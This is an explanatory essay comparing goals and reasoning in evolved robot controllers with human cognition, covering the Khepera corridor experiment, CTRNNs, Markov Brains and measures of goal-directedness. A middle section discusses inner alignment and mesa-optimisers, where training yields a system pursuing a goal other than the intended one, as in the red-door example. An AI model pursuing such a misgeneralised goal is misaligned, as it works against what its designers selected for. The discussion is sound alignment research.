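# Goals and Reasoning in Evolved Robot Controllers, Compared with Human Cognition

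## How robot controllers are evolved, and what counts as a goal or as reasoning

Evolutionary robotics is the part of artificial life research in which people produce robots, or more often the programs that control them, by a process modelled on Darwinian evolution. In *Evolutionary Robotics*, Floreano (2005) describes how the engineer chooses the components of the control system and the criterion for selection, and an evolutionary search finds a combination that works while the robot moves about in its surroundings. The result is an evolved controller, usually a small neural network whose connection strengths are set by the search rather than the engineer.

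Floreano and Keller (2010), in *Evolution of Adaptive Behaviour in Robots by Means of Darwinian Selection*, credit the idea of evolving machines to Alan Turing, who suggested in the 1950s that intelligent machines would be too hard for a person to design but that mutation and selective reproduction might produce them. Experiments on autonomous robots began only in the early 1990s. Some groups evolve controllers entirely on physical robots, while others evolve them in simulation and then copy the best one into a robot. Performance can drop at that step because the simulation differs from the real world in unexpected ways. The International Society for Artificial Life describes this "reality gap" as a notorious but shrinking difficulty.

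Experimenters who evolve a controller have to specify a standard of success but little else. Husbands, Harvey and colleagues (1997), in *Artificial Evolution*, count it as an advantage that the method needs no assumptions about how a robot achieves a behaviour, as long as the evaluation covers the behaviour itself. Evolved controllers also interest people who wonder how strange a mind could be, because a mechanism nobody specified need not resemble an engineer's design or the way a person would do the same task. Whether such controllers pursue different ends from ours, or reach decisions differently, is an empirical question, but it is hard to answer until "goal" and "reasoning" have fixed meanings.

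### One run, from genotype to next generation

Floreano and Mondada (1994), in *Automatic Creation of an Autonomous Agent*, evolved a controller entirely on a real robot. Its task was one of the simplest in robotics, driving around without hitting things. The robot was a Khepera, a disc 55 mm across that weighs 70 g and has two wheels, each of which can turn in either direction. It has eight infrared sensors that detect nearby objects, six on one side of the body and two on the other. The robot drove in a looping corridor 8 to 12 cm wide.

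The genotype, the thing that evolves, was a list of about twenty numbers. Sixteen set the strengths of the connections from the eight sensors to the two motor units. The rest set a threshold for each motor unit and the feedback connections within the motor layer. Floreano and Mondada began with 80 lists of random values between −0.5 and 0.5.

To test each list, a workstation decoded it into a network, connected the network to the robot's sensors and motors, and recorded a score while the robot drove for 80 actions of 300 milliseconds each (24 seconds in total). The connection strengths stayed fixed during each trial, so the robot did not learn. Between trials, the workstation ran the wheels at random speeds for five seconds so that the place where one controller stopped would not help or hurt the next controller's score.

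After the eightieth trial, the program drew parents at random, with odds that rose with their scores, and copied their lists (selection). It paired the copies and, with probability 0.1, swapped the ends of the two lists at a random point (crossover). With probability 0.2, it shifted a number up or down by a random amount of at most 0.5 (mutation). The 80 new lists replaced the old ones, and the trials began again. One generation took about 39 minutes, so all 100 took about 65 hours.

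Other groups use variations of the same loop. Husbands and colleagues, for instance, argue for genotypes that can grow longer, so that a lineage can add to its network as experimenters make the task harder.

### The navigation score

Copying, crossover and mutation work the same way whatever the task. Only the fitness function, the rule that scores behaviour and so decides which controllers enter the next generation, has anything to do with driving. Floreano and Mondada used

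Φ = V (1 − √Δv) (1 − i)

where every quantity runs from 0 to 1. V is the average rotation speed of the two wheels, whichever way they turn, as a fraction of the maximum. Δv is the difference between the two signed wheel speeds, scaled so that 0 means the wheels turn together and 1 means they turn at full speed in opposite directions. The last term, i, is the reading of whichever proximity sensor is most active: 0 with nothing in range, 1 with a wall right up against the robot. The workstation computed Φ at every step, and a controller's fitness was the average over its trial.

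A few cases show what the formula rewards. The sensor reading for the wall-hugging robot is an invented but plausible one.

| Behaviour | V | Δv | i | Φ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight at full speed, open floor | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Shallow curve, one wheel at 100% and the other at 92% | 0.96 | 0.04 | 0 | 0.77 |
| Spinning on the spot at full speed | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.00 |
| Spinning on the spot at half speed | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.15 |
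| Straight at full speed, hugging a wall | 1 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.10 |

Because the terms are multiplied, a robot that does badly on one cannot make up the loss on the others. The square root penalizes even slight steering heavily. In the second row, a Δv of only 0.04 lowers the score by a fifth. A slow spin still scores a little, so the formula discourages spinning but doesn't rule it out. Without the middle term, the robot spinning at full speed on open floor would score a perfect 1. Floreano and Mondada removed that term for a later experiment with a battery-charging robot, and pointed out in *Evolution of Homing Navigation in a Real Mobile Robot* that spinning far from the walls would then score reasonably well.

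In the 1994 runs the best robots of the first generations crept straight ahead at about 2 mm per second while most of the others rotated in place. By around the fiftieth generation the best ones drove smooth laps without touching the walls. Two features of their driving appear nowhere in the formula. The robots always drove with the six-sensor side in front, although Φ is the same in both directions, because those that drove the other way got stuck in corners and left few copies. And they never used their full speed. The maximum was 80 mm per second and the best robots peaked at 48, even when the experimenters let evolution run to generation 200. (Later accounts of the work put the cruising speed at about half the maximum, or at three quarters, so the exact figure deserves little weight.)

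The robot seems to move slowly because at higher speeds it could hit a wall between sensor readings. At 80 mm per second it travels 24 mm between readings, and in the narrowest stretch of corridor a centred robot has about 12 mm of clearance on each side. Floreano and Keller report that the robots collided often when experimenters raised the speed artificially.

### Controllers with richer memories

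The Khepera network was about as small as a useful controller can be. Much of the work on how evolved agents make decisions uses networks with more internal state, and two kinds are most relevant here.

In a continuous-time recurrent neural network, or CTRNN, the units change smoothly over time and feed back on one another. Each unit i obeys

τᵢ dyᵢ/dt = −yᵢ + Σⱼ wⱼᵢ σ(yⱼ + θⱼ) + Iᵢ

The state of the unit, yᵢ, can be thought of as the activity of a nerve cell, and dyᵢ/dt is its rate of change. The weight wⱼᵢ is the strength of the connection from unit j to unit i, and it can be negative. The bias θⱼ shifts the level at which unit j responds. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. Iᵢ is input from outside the network, such as a sensor signal, and the time constant τᵢ sets how slowly the unit responds. Evolution usually adjusts the weights, biases and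 time constants. *The Dynamics of Active Categorical Perception in an Evolved Model Agent* (Beer, 2003) analyses an agent with fourteen units, of which seven are for sensing, two are for the motors and five are in between.

The equation gives a network memory in two ways. If a unit loses all its inputs, only the −yᵢ term remains, and the state decays to about 37% of its starting value after a time τᵢ. A unit with a long time constant therefore keeps a fading trace of earlier activity. A unit can also latch into one of two states. *The Global Structure of Codimension-2 Local Bifurcations in Continuous-Time Recurrent Neural Networks* (Beer, 2021) gives the condition under which a network gains or loses resting states. For a single unit connected to itself with weight w, the condition reduces to w × σ′ = 1, where σ′ is the slope of σ. That slope never exceeds 1/4, so a unit with w greater than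 4 and a suitable bias has two stable resting states. A brief input can switch the unit from one to the other, which lets it store one bit even though no component is labelled as memory.

Beer also notes that CTRNNs can approximate any dynamics, given enough units, so choosing a CTRNN does little to determine what mechanism evolution will find. CTRNNs are still widely used for artificial agents, according to *Nonequilibrium Thermodynamics of Associative Memory Continuous-Time Recurrent Neural Networks* (2025).

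A Markov Brain updates in discrete steps. *Markov Brains* (Hintze, Edlund and colleagues, 2017) describes it as a row of values, called the state buffer, and a set of logic gates that read some of those values and write others. Part of the buffer holds sensor readings, part holds motor commands, and the rest is hidden. At each update, all the gates read the current buffer and together produce the next one. In a deterministic gate, a table fixes the output for each input. For example, a gate with two inputs and one output might return 1 only when both inputs are 1. In a probabilistic gate, the table lists the probability of every possible output for each input.

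A CTRNN applies one equation to every unit, and the experimenter commonly fixes the layout. In a Markov Brain, each gate can compute something different, and the evolving genome determines which gates exist, what they compute and which parts of the buffer they connect. The genome can run to 20,000 numbers, and certain pairs of numbers mark the start of a gene for a gate, much as start codons do in DNA. Hidden values provide memory. For example, one gate can copy a sensor reading into a hidden value, and another can compare that value with the sensor at the next update. The second gate then signals change, which a single sensor reading cannot show. *The evolution of representation in simple cognitive networks* (Marstaller, Hintze and Adami, 2012) points out that a deterministic Markov Brain reduces to a set of Boolean logic functions, which makes it easier to inspect, even if its overall working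 remains hard to follow.

### Three things that people call a goal

The corridor robot's controller exists because the experimenters selected for high Φ, but maximising Φ need not be the robot's goal or describe anything the controller does. The network receives only eight sensor readings. The workstation calculates Φ and uses it after the trial to decide which lists to copy. No part of the robot contains the formula or registers the result.

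On a second answer, a goal is an outcome that the controller brings about by adjusting its behaviour when circumstances change. If an experimenter pushes the system off course and it gets back to the same outcome, perhaps by another route, that is evidence of a goal. Floreano and Mondada did something like this when they displaced the best robot from its usual combination of speed, straightness and distance from obstacles, and found that it returned. They also moved their best controllers to other rooms, other lighting and other Khepera bodies, where the robots still avoided objects they had never met. In this sense, it seems fair to call an unobstructed path a goal of the controller.

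The robot's cruising speed is harder to count as a goal. Floreano and Mondada call it self-regulation, but that overstates what the network does. The network has no input for the robot's actual speed, so if a sticky floor slowed the robot down, the network couldn't directly detect the change and compensate. Evolution adjusted the top speed to the slow sensors over generations, and each robot inherited weights that happen to produce a safe speed. So evolution can select for an outcome that the controller doesn't itself pursue. A controller may also pursue something that coincided with high scores in the corridor but doesn't elsewhere.

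A goal can also be something an observer attributes to the robot. Someone who watches the robot slow down and turn will naturally say that it wants to avoid the wall. Philosophers call this the intentional stance, which means predicting a system's behaviour by treating it as if it had beliefs and desires and acted sensibly on them. The predictions are often right, which makes the stance useful, but they don't show what mechanism produces the behaviour. According to Floreano, the neurophysiologist Valentino Braitenberg first suggested evolving robots to show that simple circuits can display apparently complex behaviour. Researchers also describe robots in terms of goals and reasoning. In the follow-up paper, Floreano and Mondada write of a robot that "starts planning" its route and of sub-goals that the agent creates. These descriptions may be justified, but they are hypotheses about what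 happens inside the robot, and its trajectory alone cannot confirm them.

Scientists and philosophers disagreed about the use of goals to explain behaviour before these experiments. In *Goals, No-Goals and Own Goals* (1989), a debate between three scientists and three philosophers, David McFarland doubted that the science of animal behaviour needs the concept, while Alan Montefiore held that any account of meaningful language, and so of human behaviour, requires it. McFarland could be right about animals and Montefiore about humans. *When we speak about entities 'wanting' things, or having 'goal-directed behaviour'*, a post on the Alignment Forum, attributes some of the confusion to specialisation, because the people who know one kind of system well enough to draw the distinctions talk mostly to others who study the same kind. Formal measures of goal-directedness are meant to replace such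 judgements with a number. Here, "the controller's goal" without a qualifier means what the controller steers towards.

### A working test for reasoning

Here, reasoning means choosing an action by combining stored information, or a model of the world, with current sensor readings. A simple test is to keep those readings the same while varying what happened earlier. If the action changes, the choice depends on something the sensors do not currently supply; otherwise, the controller is only reacting.

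Suppose a lamp flashes on a robot's left or right, with equal odds, and goes dark. A few seconds later the robot reaches a junction and has to turn towards the side where the lamp was. Its sensor readings at the junction are the same in both cases, so it can do better than chance only if it has kept one bit of information, namely which side the lamp was on.

Marstaller and colleagues turned this idea into a quantity, R, the information that a controller's internal states share with the environment once one takes the sensors into account. *Information-theoretic neuro-correlates boost evolution of cognitive systems* (2015) uses the same measure:

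R = I(E:M | S) = I(E:M) − I(E:M:S)

Here E is the state of the environment, M is the internal states and S is the sensors. I(E:M) is the information shared by the environment and the internal states, and I(E:M:S) is the part of it that the sensors also share. In the junction example, R is one bit if the robot has stored the side of the flash. If the lamp stayed on and in view, R for the side would be zero even if the network copied it perfectly, because the sensors would already supply that information.

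The behavioural test and R can give different results, as the Khepera controller shows. A classic hand-designed vehicle, which links each sensor directly to the motors, gets stuck when two symmetrically placed sensors respond equally, because it has no basis for turning one way rather than the other. The evolved robots never got stuck in this way. Their motor units feed back on themselves, so the same sensor readings can lead to different movements depending on what the robot has just been doing. This is enough to pass the behavioural test, which sets only a low minimum. R also requires the stored information to be about the world, whereas this network mainly carries forward a trace of its own last motor command, which few people would call reasoning.

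R measures a correlation, so it can count information about the world that plays no part in a network's choices. Testing whether the network uses that information requires altering its internal state and seeing whether its behaviour changes. Marstaller and colleagues also exclude information about imagined worlds from R. This keeps the measure well defined, but it leaves out much of what people do when they think ahead.

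People can represent a state of affairs that does not yet exist and aim at it. They can compare several actions by imagining how each would turn out before trying any. They can also explain their choices to someone else, and sometimes they change their minds when that person objects. It makes sense to compare evolved controllers with these features of human planning and explanation, which are close to the traditional picture in cognitive science. Beer summarises that picture as the manipulation of language-like symbols by formal rules. Husbands and colleagues consider a focus on abstract problem solving and deliberate thought far too narrow a notion of intelligence, and they count insects as intelligent. Their point matters for the comparison because people also walk down corridors without deliberating. Comparing a wall-avoiding robot with a person planning a holiday would exaggerate the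 difference between robots and people, so it is fairer to compare the robot with a person doing the same task.

### What "alien" could mean

The claim that evolved minds are alien to ours combines three claims, any one of which could be true while the others are false.

An evolved controller may have a different goal from the one its designer intended. To test this, researchers need to know which outcome they selected for, then change the conditions so that this outcome no longer occurs together with the things that usually accompany it. If the controller pursues one of those things instead, its goal differs from the designer's. This test doesn't establish whether its goal also differs from human goals. Theory can suggest which goals selection tends to favour, but researchers can only tell what a particular controller pursues by observing its behaviour under changed conditions.

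Or it may mean that the controller produces the same behaviour as a person through a different process. Observing behaviour gives only weak evidence of this, since very different mechanisms can produce the same movements. Researchers have to record the network's states, cut connections, measure quantities such as R and work out the dynamics. They can do this far more completely with an evolved network than with a brain, so the comparison is uneven.

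The remaining possibility is that a controller matches people on average but makes different errors, failing in some cases where they succeed. The best evidence comes from giving both the same task and comparing where they make mistakes. Reports of unexpected solutions are also relevant, but people tend to write up the striking cases, so these reports are little help in estimating how common such solutions are.

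Beer's agent, which evolved to catch falling circles and avoid falling diamonds, made distinctive errors. Its score during evolution came from 24 trials with evenly spaced starting positions. The best agent achieved 99.83% of the possible score on those trials and 97.08% on 10,000 random starting positions. It performed poorly on circles in two broad regions between the starting positions used during evolution. It also caught every diamond that started exactly above it, because its body, network and surroundings were mirror-symmetric and nothing made it move to one side. The average score of 97% does not reveal either fault. The first resulted from the choice of trials and the second from the symmetry of the design, and neither depends on the agent having a strange goal.

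## What theory predicts about evolved goals and reasoning

Selection in the corridor experiment depended only on how the robot drove, so two networks that drove identically would have been equally likely to be selected, even if their units worked differently. This is the main theoretical reason to expect evolved controllers to be unlike us. The main reason to expect some similarity is that there may be few good ways to do a given task with unreliable evidence and too little memory, and a robot and a person can face the same task under those same limits.

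### The case for difference

Selection depends partly on mechanism. If small mutations wreck a network, its offspring score badly, so fragile mechanisms tend to die out. Because evolutionary search proceeds by small changes, it also rarely finds a mechanism whose half-finished versions perform poorly. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) calls this condition reachability. These two effects favour mechanisms that are sturdy and easy to reach from random starting values, but give no advantage to resemblance to human thought, which had a very different starting point.

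Harvey, in *Evolution and the Origins of the Rational*, treats evolved robots as existence proofs. If a robot shows foresight, its physical parts are enough for foresight, and no further ingredient is essential. But he adds that the robot's success doesn't show that people or animals use a similar mechanism. He also reports that evolved networks typically contain no identifiable module for perception or planning. His summary carries some weight because he is an experienced researcher, but the detailed evidence has to come from dissecting particular networks.

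The argument from behaviour to mechanism matters more if there are many ways to build a mind. The philosopher Aaron Sloman wrote about the space of possible minds in 1984, and *Cognition spaces* (Solé, Seoane and colleagues, 2026), which cites his essay, tries to map part of that space. One of its maps places animals, robots and software along three axes: agency, computational complexity and the complexity of interactions with other agents. Large regions of this map are empty. Animals spread widely along the agency axis, while artificial systems cluster at low agency, though some have high computational complexity.

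Solé and colleagues define agency strictly, as a system's capacity to regulate its interactions with its surroundings so as to keep itself in existence. They propose to measure it by how strongly the system's survival depends on its own choice of actions. The Khepera robot would score close to zero, because a collision did not affect its survival and the workstation started the next trial. A controller can therefore have a goal, in that it steers towards an outcome, with almost no agency. That combination is rare among animals, and it is one way evolved robots differ from us even before we examine how their controllers work.

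The maps are weaker evidence about how many kinds of mind are possible. Their axes have no units, and Solé and colleagues place systems relative to one another by judgement. They attribute the empty regions to historical accident, physical constraints and the limits of present engineering. An evolutionary search in a robot might reach regions that no animal occupies if accident explains most of the emptiness, but not if physical constraints do. Even a wide space makes alien minds likely only if the search covers much of it, and a run like the corridor experiment covers only a tiny part.

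Evolved controllers may seem strange partly because they are compared with human reasoning. Harvey accuses philosophers of species chauvinism for treating human reasoning, usually that of educated Westerners in recent times, as the only kind. He distinguishes two meanings of "rational". People reason explicitly when they prove a theorem or plan the shape of an aircraft. A dolphin's shape is rational only in the sense that it suits swimming as well as if someone had reasoned it out. Natural selection produced this "as-if" rationality long before any animal could reason with language, and Harvey regards explicit reasoning as a late addition that happened to suit one language-using species.

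His best example falls between the dolphin's shape and the theorem. The flower *Malvastrum rotundifolium* follows the sun by day and turns overnight to face where the sun will rise. When experimenters change the direction of sunrise, some plants learn the new one in only a couple of days. The plant's position before dawn depends on stored information, so it passes the minimal behavioural test for reasoning, although nobody supposes that it thinks.

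Harvey is right that a controller's behaviour isn't irrational just because the controller lacks explicit reasoning steps. But pointing out that lack isn't chauvinism, and well-suited behaviour alone doesn't show that a robot can plan ahead or explain itself as people do.

### The gap between selection and motivation

Hubinger and colleagues distinguish a system's purpose, which is what it has been optimised to do, from its goal, which is what it optimises for, if anything. Their simplest example is a bottle cap. A designer looked through possible shapes and chose one that would keep water in a bottle, but the cap isn't trying to do anything. An evolved controller's purpose, in this sense, is to score highly on the fitness function.

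Evolutionary psychologists make the same point about animals when they call organisms executors of adaptations rather than maximisers of fitness. An animal inherits hunger, fear and an interest in mates because these helped its ancestors to reproduce. It eats because it is hungry, not because it wants to spread its genes. While conditions stay as they were for its ancestors, this difference in motive hardly affects its behaviour. Hubinger and colleagues point to people who decide not to have children as a possible case in which human aims diverge from reproductive success.

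They also give an example that doesn't involve biology. Suppose that a program learns to find its way through mazes to a door, and that every door in training is red. A program that seeks doors and a program that seeks red things would get identical training scores, but they would go to different places in a maze with blue doors and some red objects that aren't doors. Because the scores can't separate them, which one the search produces depends on luck and on how easy each is to discover. If red is easier to detect than the shape of a door, as it would be for many simple robots, the search seems more likely to produce the red-seeker.

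This is the core of what Hubinger and colleagues call the inner alignment problem, although they state it for a narrower class of systems. They reserve "optimiser" for a system that searches internally through possible actions or plans and picks those that do well by an objective represented inside it. When training produces such a system, they call it a mesa-optimiser ("mesa" is Greek for below, the opposite of "meta"), and inner alignment means getting its internal objective to match the one used in training. Whether a system qualifies as an optimiser depends on its internal structure, not its behaviour. The corridor robot almost certainly doesn't qualify, because its small network cannot store a list of options.

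The argument applies in part to evolved controllers. A simple reflex that steers towards red, with no search or represented objective, would also go to the wrong place in the second maze. Internal search adds competence in new situations. A system that plans its way to the wrong target can reach it by routes that never occurred during evolution, whereas a reflex is more likely to get stuck. Hubinger and colleagues say it is unclear whether internal search is necessary or sufficient for coherent pursuit of an objective.

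They offer a toy model of when a training process would produce internal search. Suppose an environment contains N kinds of situation, each of which needs a different policy. The outer search, here evolution, has P bits of optimisation to spend, where one bit halves the range of remaining options. It can spend them on tuning the controller for each situation, or it can spend f(x) of them on building a controller that does x bits of searching for itself whenever it meets a situation. The total optimisation per situation is then

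(P − f(x)) / N + x

Evolution must divide its tuning among all N situations, but the controller can apply all of its own search to the situation it is in. Suppose P = 400 and f(x) = x², chosen only to show the pattern. The best split is as follows.

| Kinds of situation (N) | Inherited tuning per situation (bits) | Search by the controller itself (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 199.5 | 1 |
| 10 | 37.5 | 5 |
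| 20 | 15 | 10 |
| 40 | 0 | 20 |

In the model, it is best to inherit nearly everything when there are two kinds of situation, but only a general ability to search when there are forty. Hubinger and colleagues acknowledge that the model makes questionable simplifications, such as assuming that the situations have nothing in common. Still, it fits a familiar contrast between noughts and crosses, which a few fixed rules can play perfectly, and chess, where the strongest programs of the time searched through possible moves.

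On this reasoning, most evolved controllers should be sets of tuned reflexes, because experimenters usually test them on one narrow task. The same paper also gives two reasons to be less certain of this prediction. First, memory makes internal search easier to build, and CTRNNs and Markov Brains both have memory. Second, indirect genetic encoding may favour internal search. A human genome specifies a brain only loosely, which puts pressure on the brain's design to be compact, and a general search procedure can be a compact substitute for a long list of responses. The Khepera genotype listed every connection strength directly, so it created no such pressure. Harvey describes other encodings that work more like a recipe than a blueprint, and these could create it.

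The model concerns how a controller chooses, not which goal it has. Some experimenters have evolved the motives themselves. (The argument that competition would make AI systems selfish is different again, since it concerns which systems spread.)

### Pope's objection to the analogy

Hubinger and colleagues call the comparison with human evolution an "evocative analogy" and say in a footnote that they don't expect it to survive intense scrutiny. Quintin Pope has supplied some. Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, attacks the use of human history to forecast a sudden jump in what AI systems can do, which is the "sharp left turn" of his title. The animals of one generation, he says, take many billions of learning steps between them. Then they die, what they learned is lost, and differences in breeding success shift the population's inherited traits only slightly.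 He concludes that the human jump in ability happened for reasons specific to evolution and tells us little about AI training. (The loss isn't total, since many animals teach or imitate, but that is a quarrel about degree.)

*Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* objects that this reasoning would rule out most arguments from comparable cases, because it bars people from citing a past case once they understand its particular mechanism. A commenter on the *Response* replies that similar-looking cases support no inference from one to the other if their causes differ. In the commenter's example, an ordinary carmaker would learn nothing from the accidents of Evo-Inc, an imaginary carmaker that fits landmines as hubcaps.

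The rejoinder's test is the right one, and evolved controllers largely pass it because variation and selection produced both the animals and the robots. The inference doesn't have to cross from one kind of process to another, as it does when people reason from human evolution to ordinary AI training. The corridor run was still tiny compared with animal evolution, an experimenter chose the score, and the robots didn't learn anything during a trial that could be lost when it ended. But the red-door argument depends only on two policies being able to earn the same score, which is true however large the population is.

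In a separate comment, Pope argues that white-box optimisation controls a system better than black-box optimisation, even if the people using it don't understand the system's insides. White-box methods use the system's internal parameters to work out which adjustments would improve the score. Black-box methods, including those used in evolutionary robotics, try variants and use only the results. If Pope is right, mismatches between what experimenters select for and what they get should be more common in evolved controllers than in networks trained by the usual methods. Pope asserts that white-box optimisation gives better control but doesn't measure the difference.

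### The case for likeness

Selection may not favor one mechanism over another if both produce the same behavior, but most mechanisms fail at a hard enough task. Suppose a robot must go to a lamp that is equally likely to be on its left or its right. Each reading from its light sensor gives the correct side with probability 0.75, independently of the others. The robot takes several readings before it moves.

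By Bayes' rule, each "right" reading multiplies the odds in favour of the right side by 3 (0.75 divided by 0.25), and each "left" reading divides them by 3. After r "right" readings and l "left" readings, the odds are therefore 3 to the power of r − l. With two more "right" readings than "left" ones, the odds are 9 to 1, a probability of 0.9. For a given difference, the order and total number of readings don't matter. Any system that chooses as well as possible must therefore act on the sign of r − l, whether it is a brain, an electronic circuit or a person calculating on paper.

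Limited memory narrows the options further. A controller that keeps separate tallies of up to ten readings in all needs 66 distinct internal states, while one that keeps only the difference needs 21. If states are scarce, evolution is more likely to favour the difference. If they are scarcer still, the controller might have to stop counting at two in either direction, which would cause errors on some sequences. For example, four "right" readings followed by three "left" ones should send the robot right. But the counter reaches its limit of two after the second reading, the last three readings take it to minus one, and the robot goes left. A person whose memory saturated in the same way would make the same error. Shared memory limits could therefore lead robots and people to fail on the same sequences as well as succeed on the same ones, and experimenters can check this by giving both the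 same sequences.

Hubinger and colleagues describe another such pressure. A list of every turn in a long maze takes more storage than a general procedure for solving mazes, so a training process that favours short programs might find the general procedure even if it used only one maze. To that extent, small genomes and small networks favour methods that people would recognise.

The maps in *Cognition spaces* also give this side some support, since they show dense clusters as well as gaps. Solé and colleagues read such clusters as recurrent combinations of traits, which one would expect if similar problems kept producing similar solutions. But engineers copied many of the artificial systems in the maps from animals, and related animals inherit traits from common ancestors, so neither kind of similarity counts as independent rediscovery.

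Evolution also does not always produce the best rule, because a controller only has to outscore its rivals. A robot that relies on its last reading would be right three times in four, and that rule may survive for a long time if the rest of the population does no better. The convergence argument is strongest for tasks in which the best rule is simple and small improvements in accuracy steadily raise the score. It is weak for tasks with many equally good solutions, such as driving round an empty room.

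### Same computation, different mechanism

Even a fully successful convergence argument is about what a system computes, and we can infer little from it about how the system does so. *Interpreting Dynamical Systems as Bayesian Reasoners* (Virgo, Biehl and McGregor, 2021) describes two idealised machines that make this distinction precise. Both receive a series of inputs of two kinds, but one keeps a separate count of each kind, while the other stores only the difference between the counts.

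A robot that turns according to the difference will behave identically with either machine, for every possible sequence of readings. Subtraction converts the counting machine's state into the difference machine's state, but the conversion can't be reversed, because a difference of 2 could come from counts of 2 and 0 or of 100 and 98.

The counting machine's extra information doesn't help in the original task, but it would if the robot had to estimate how strongly the source of its readings favors one kind. Suppose the machine starts by treating every possible share as equally likely. After 2 readings of the first kind and none of the second, it could estimate the first kind's share at 75%. After 100 and 98, it could estimate 50.5%. The difference machine is in the same state in both cases, so it can't distinguish them.

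If one of these machines were a person and the other an evolved controller, it would be misleading to say simply that they reason alike or that they don't, because they compute the same answer from the same evidence but in ways that leave them differently prepared for a new question. Selection on the original task alone couldn't have favoured either one, unless extra memory lowered fitness.

### The intentional stance and its formal versions

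An observer who takes the intentional stance will say that the lamp robot wants to reach the lamp and believes the lamp is on the right. According to *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024), the philosopher Daniel Dennett considers such descriptions justified whenever they help to predict the system's behaviour.

Harvey agrees that such language suits behaviour but objects to it in descriptions of mechanism. His example is a toy vehicle with two photocells at the front, each wired to the wheel on the opposite side so that more light makes the wheel turn faster. Light on the left speeds up the right wheel, so the vehicle turns left, towards the light. People reasonably say that it seeks light, since it will chase a moving lamp, but the mechanism contains only photocells, wires and motors. Harvey is just as strict about internal representations. He argues that a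 symbol represents something only when someone uses it to represent that thing to someone, so a network contains representations only relative to an observer who divides it into parts and treats the parts as communicating. Marstaller and colleagues' measure R avoids the need for such a division by counting shared information, although it still depends on which features of the environment the experimenter includes.

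Virgo and colleagues ask when an observer may consistently treat a machine's internal states as beliefs. For them a machine is a set of states and a rule, possibly with an element of chance, for moving to a new state when an input arrives. An interpretation adds two things. One is a map ψ, which assigns to each state y a set of probabilities for some hidden fact h, such as the side the lamp is on. The other is a model φ of how likely each input s is, given each possible h. The interpretation is consistent if the probabilities change as Bayes' rule requires whenever the machine moves from y to a new state y′:

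ψ(h | y) × φ(s | h) = ψ(s | y) × ψ(h | y′)

Here ψ(s | y) is the probability that the interpretation assigns to the next input. The difference machine passes the test. For example, when it has received one more "right" reading than "left" ones, the interpretation assigns a probability of 0.75 to the lamp being on the right. The probability of another "right" reading is then 0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25 = 0.625. If that reading arrives, the difference becomes 2 and the probability assigned to the lamp being on the right becomes 0.9. The left side of the equation is 0.75 × 0.75, the right side is 0.625 × 0.9, and both equal 0.5625.

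But the machine only adds and subtracts 1. The sensor reliability of 0.75 is part of the interpretation, and other figures work equally well. If an observer assumes that readings are correct 60% of the time, a difference of 2 corresponds to odds of 2.25 to 1, or a probability of about 0.69, and the equation still holds. An observer could even assume that the sensor usually reports the wrong side, and read the same state as confidence that the lamp is on the left. All these interpretations fit the machine's internal workings. Virgo and colleagues accept this and say that the internal dynamics alone can't determine which consistent interpretation to choose.

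The equation also leaves out the actual lamp. Virgo and colleagues do this on purpose, so that a system can count as a consistent reasoner with false beliefs, for example after someone moves it to a new environment. They suggest in a footnote that what a designer intended or what evolution selected for might help to choose among interpretations. Evolved robots have an advantage over animals here because their selection history is on record. But that history may not settle the choice, because it only shows which interpretations made the controller successful in the conditions where it evolved, and several can be equally successful there, as in the red-door example.

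Still, for a given interpretation of a given machine, the equation either holds or fails. Every machine has a trivial interpretation, in which there is nothing to learn, but many have no other. In particular, if a machine has finitely many states and any input can take it from any state to any other, no informative interpretation is consistent. So finding that a controller has an informative interpretation is a substantive discovery, even if it has several. The theory covers only beliefs. Actions and goals remain for later work.

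### Measuring goal-directedness

MacDermott and colleagues turn Dennett's idea into a measure called maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG). Roughly, MEG is how much better an observer can predict a system's choices by assuming that it pursues a given goal than by guessing at random.

The calculation begins with a utility function U, a rule that assigns a value to each outcome. For the lamp, U could be +1 if the robot reaches it and −1 otherwise. A real robot may be clumsy, so it would be unfair to compare it only with a perfect lamp-seeker. Instead, MacDermott and colleagues consider every average utility that a policy could achieve, and for each of them take the most random policy that achieves it. These model policies range from hopeless to perfect but assume nothing about the robot beyond its level of success. MEG uses whichever of them predicts the robot best:

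MEG(π) = max over π* of E [ Σ ( log π*(D | Pa) − log(1/n) ) ]

In this formula, π is the robot's actual policy and π* is a model policy. D is a decision, Pa is whatever the decision depends on, and n is the number of options. The sum runs over all the robot's decisions, and E is the average over what the robot actually does. With natural logarithms, the result is in nats, and one nat is about 1.44 bits.

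Suppose now that the robot sees the lamp clearly, makes one choice between left and right, and turns towards the lamp in 90% of trials. The lamp is on either side with equal odds. For one choice of this kind, each model policy turns towards the lamp with some fixed probability q. The best prediction uses q = 0.9, and its average log probability is

0.9 ln 0.9 + 0.1 ln 0.1 ≈ −0.325

A random guess has ln ½ ≈ −0.693. The difference is about 0.37 nats. It equals ln 2 minus the entropy of (0.9, 0.1), where entropy measures how unpredictable the choice is. MacDermott and colleagues get 0.19 nats for a mouse that moves towards cheese 80% of the time and 0.69 for one that always does. The formula for the lamp robot gives the same figures at 80% and 100%.

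Suppose instead that the experimenter leaves the lamp on the left in every trial. A robot with no light sensor, whose motors are biased so that it turns left 90% of the time, will reach the lamp in 90% of trials. Its MEG for the lamp is also 0.37 nats. This value is correct, because "it seeks the lamp" does predict the robot's behaviour under these conditions. However, "it turns left" predicts the same behaviour, and no behaviour could distinguish the two descriptions while the lamp stays on the left.

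Once the lamp changes sides at random, the left-turning robot reaches it only half the time. No model of lamp-seeking predicts its choices better than chance, so its MEG falls to zero.

| Controller | MEG, lamp always on the left | MEG, lamp on a random side |
|---|---|---|
| Turns towards the lamp in 90% of trials | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| Turns left in 90% of trials, wherever the lamp is | 0.37 | 0 |
| Turns away from the lamp in 90% of trials | 0.37 | 0.37 |
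| Turns at random | 0 | 0 |

The lamp has to be equally likely to be on the left or the right, or the experimenter has to correct for the imbalance. If the lamp moves but is on the left in 80% of trials, the blind robot still reaches it 74% of the time and scores about 0.12. The third row follows from the definition of MEG, which measures how unlikely it is that the result is an accident. A robot that reliably avoids the lamp is as predictable as one that reliably seeks it. MacDermott and colleagues mention the option of making the score negative when the robot does worse than chance.

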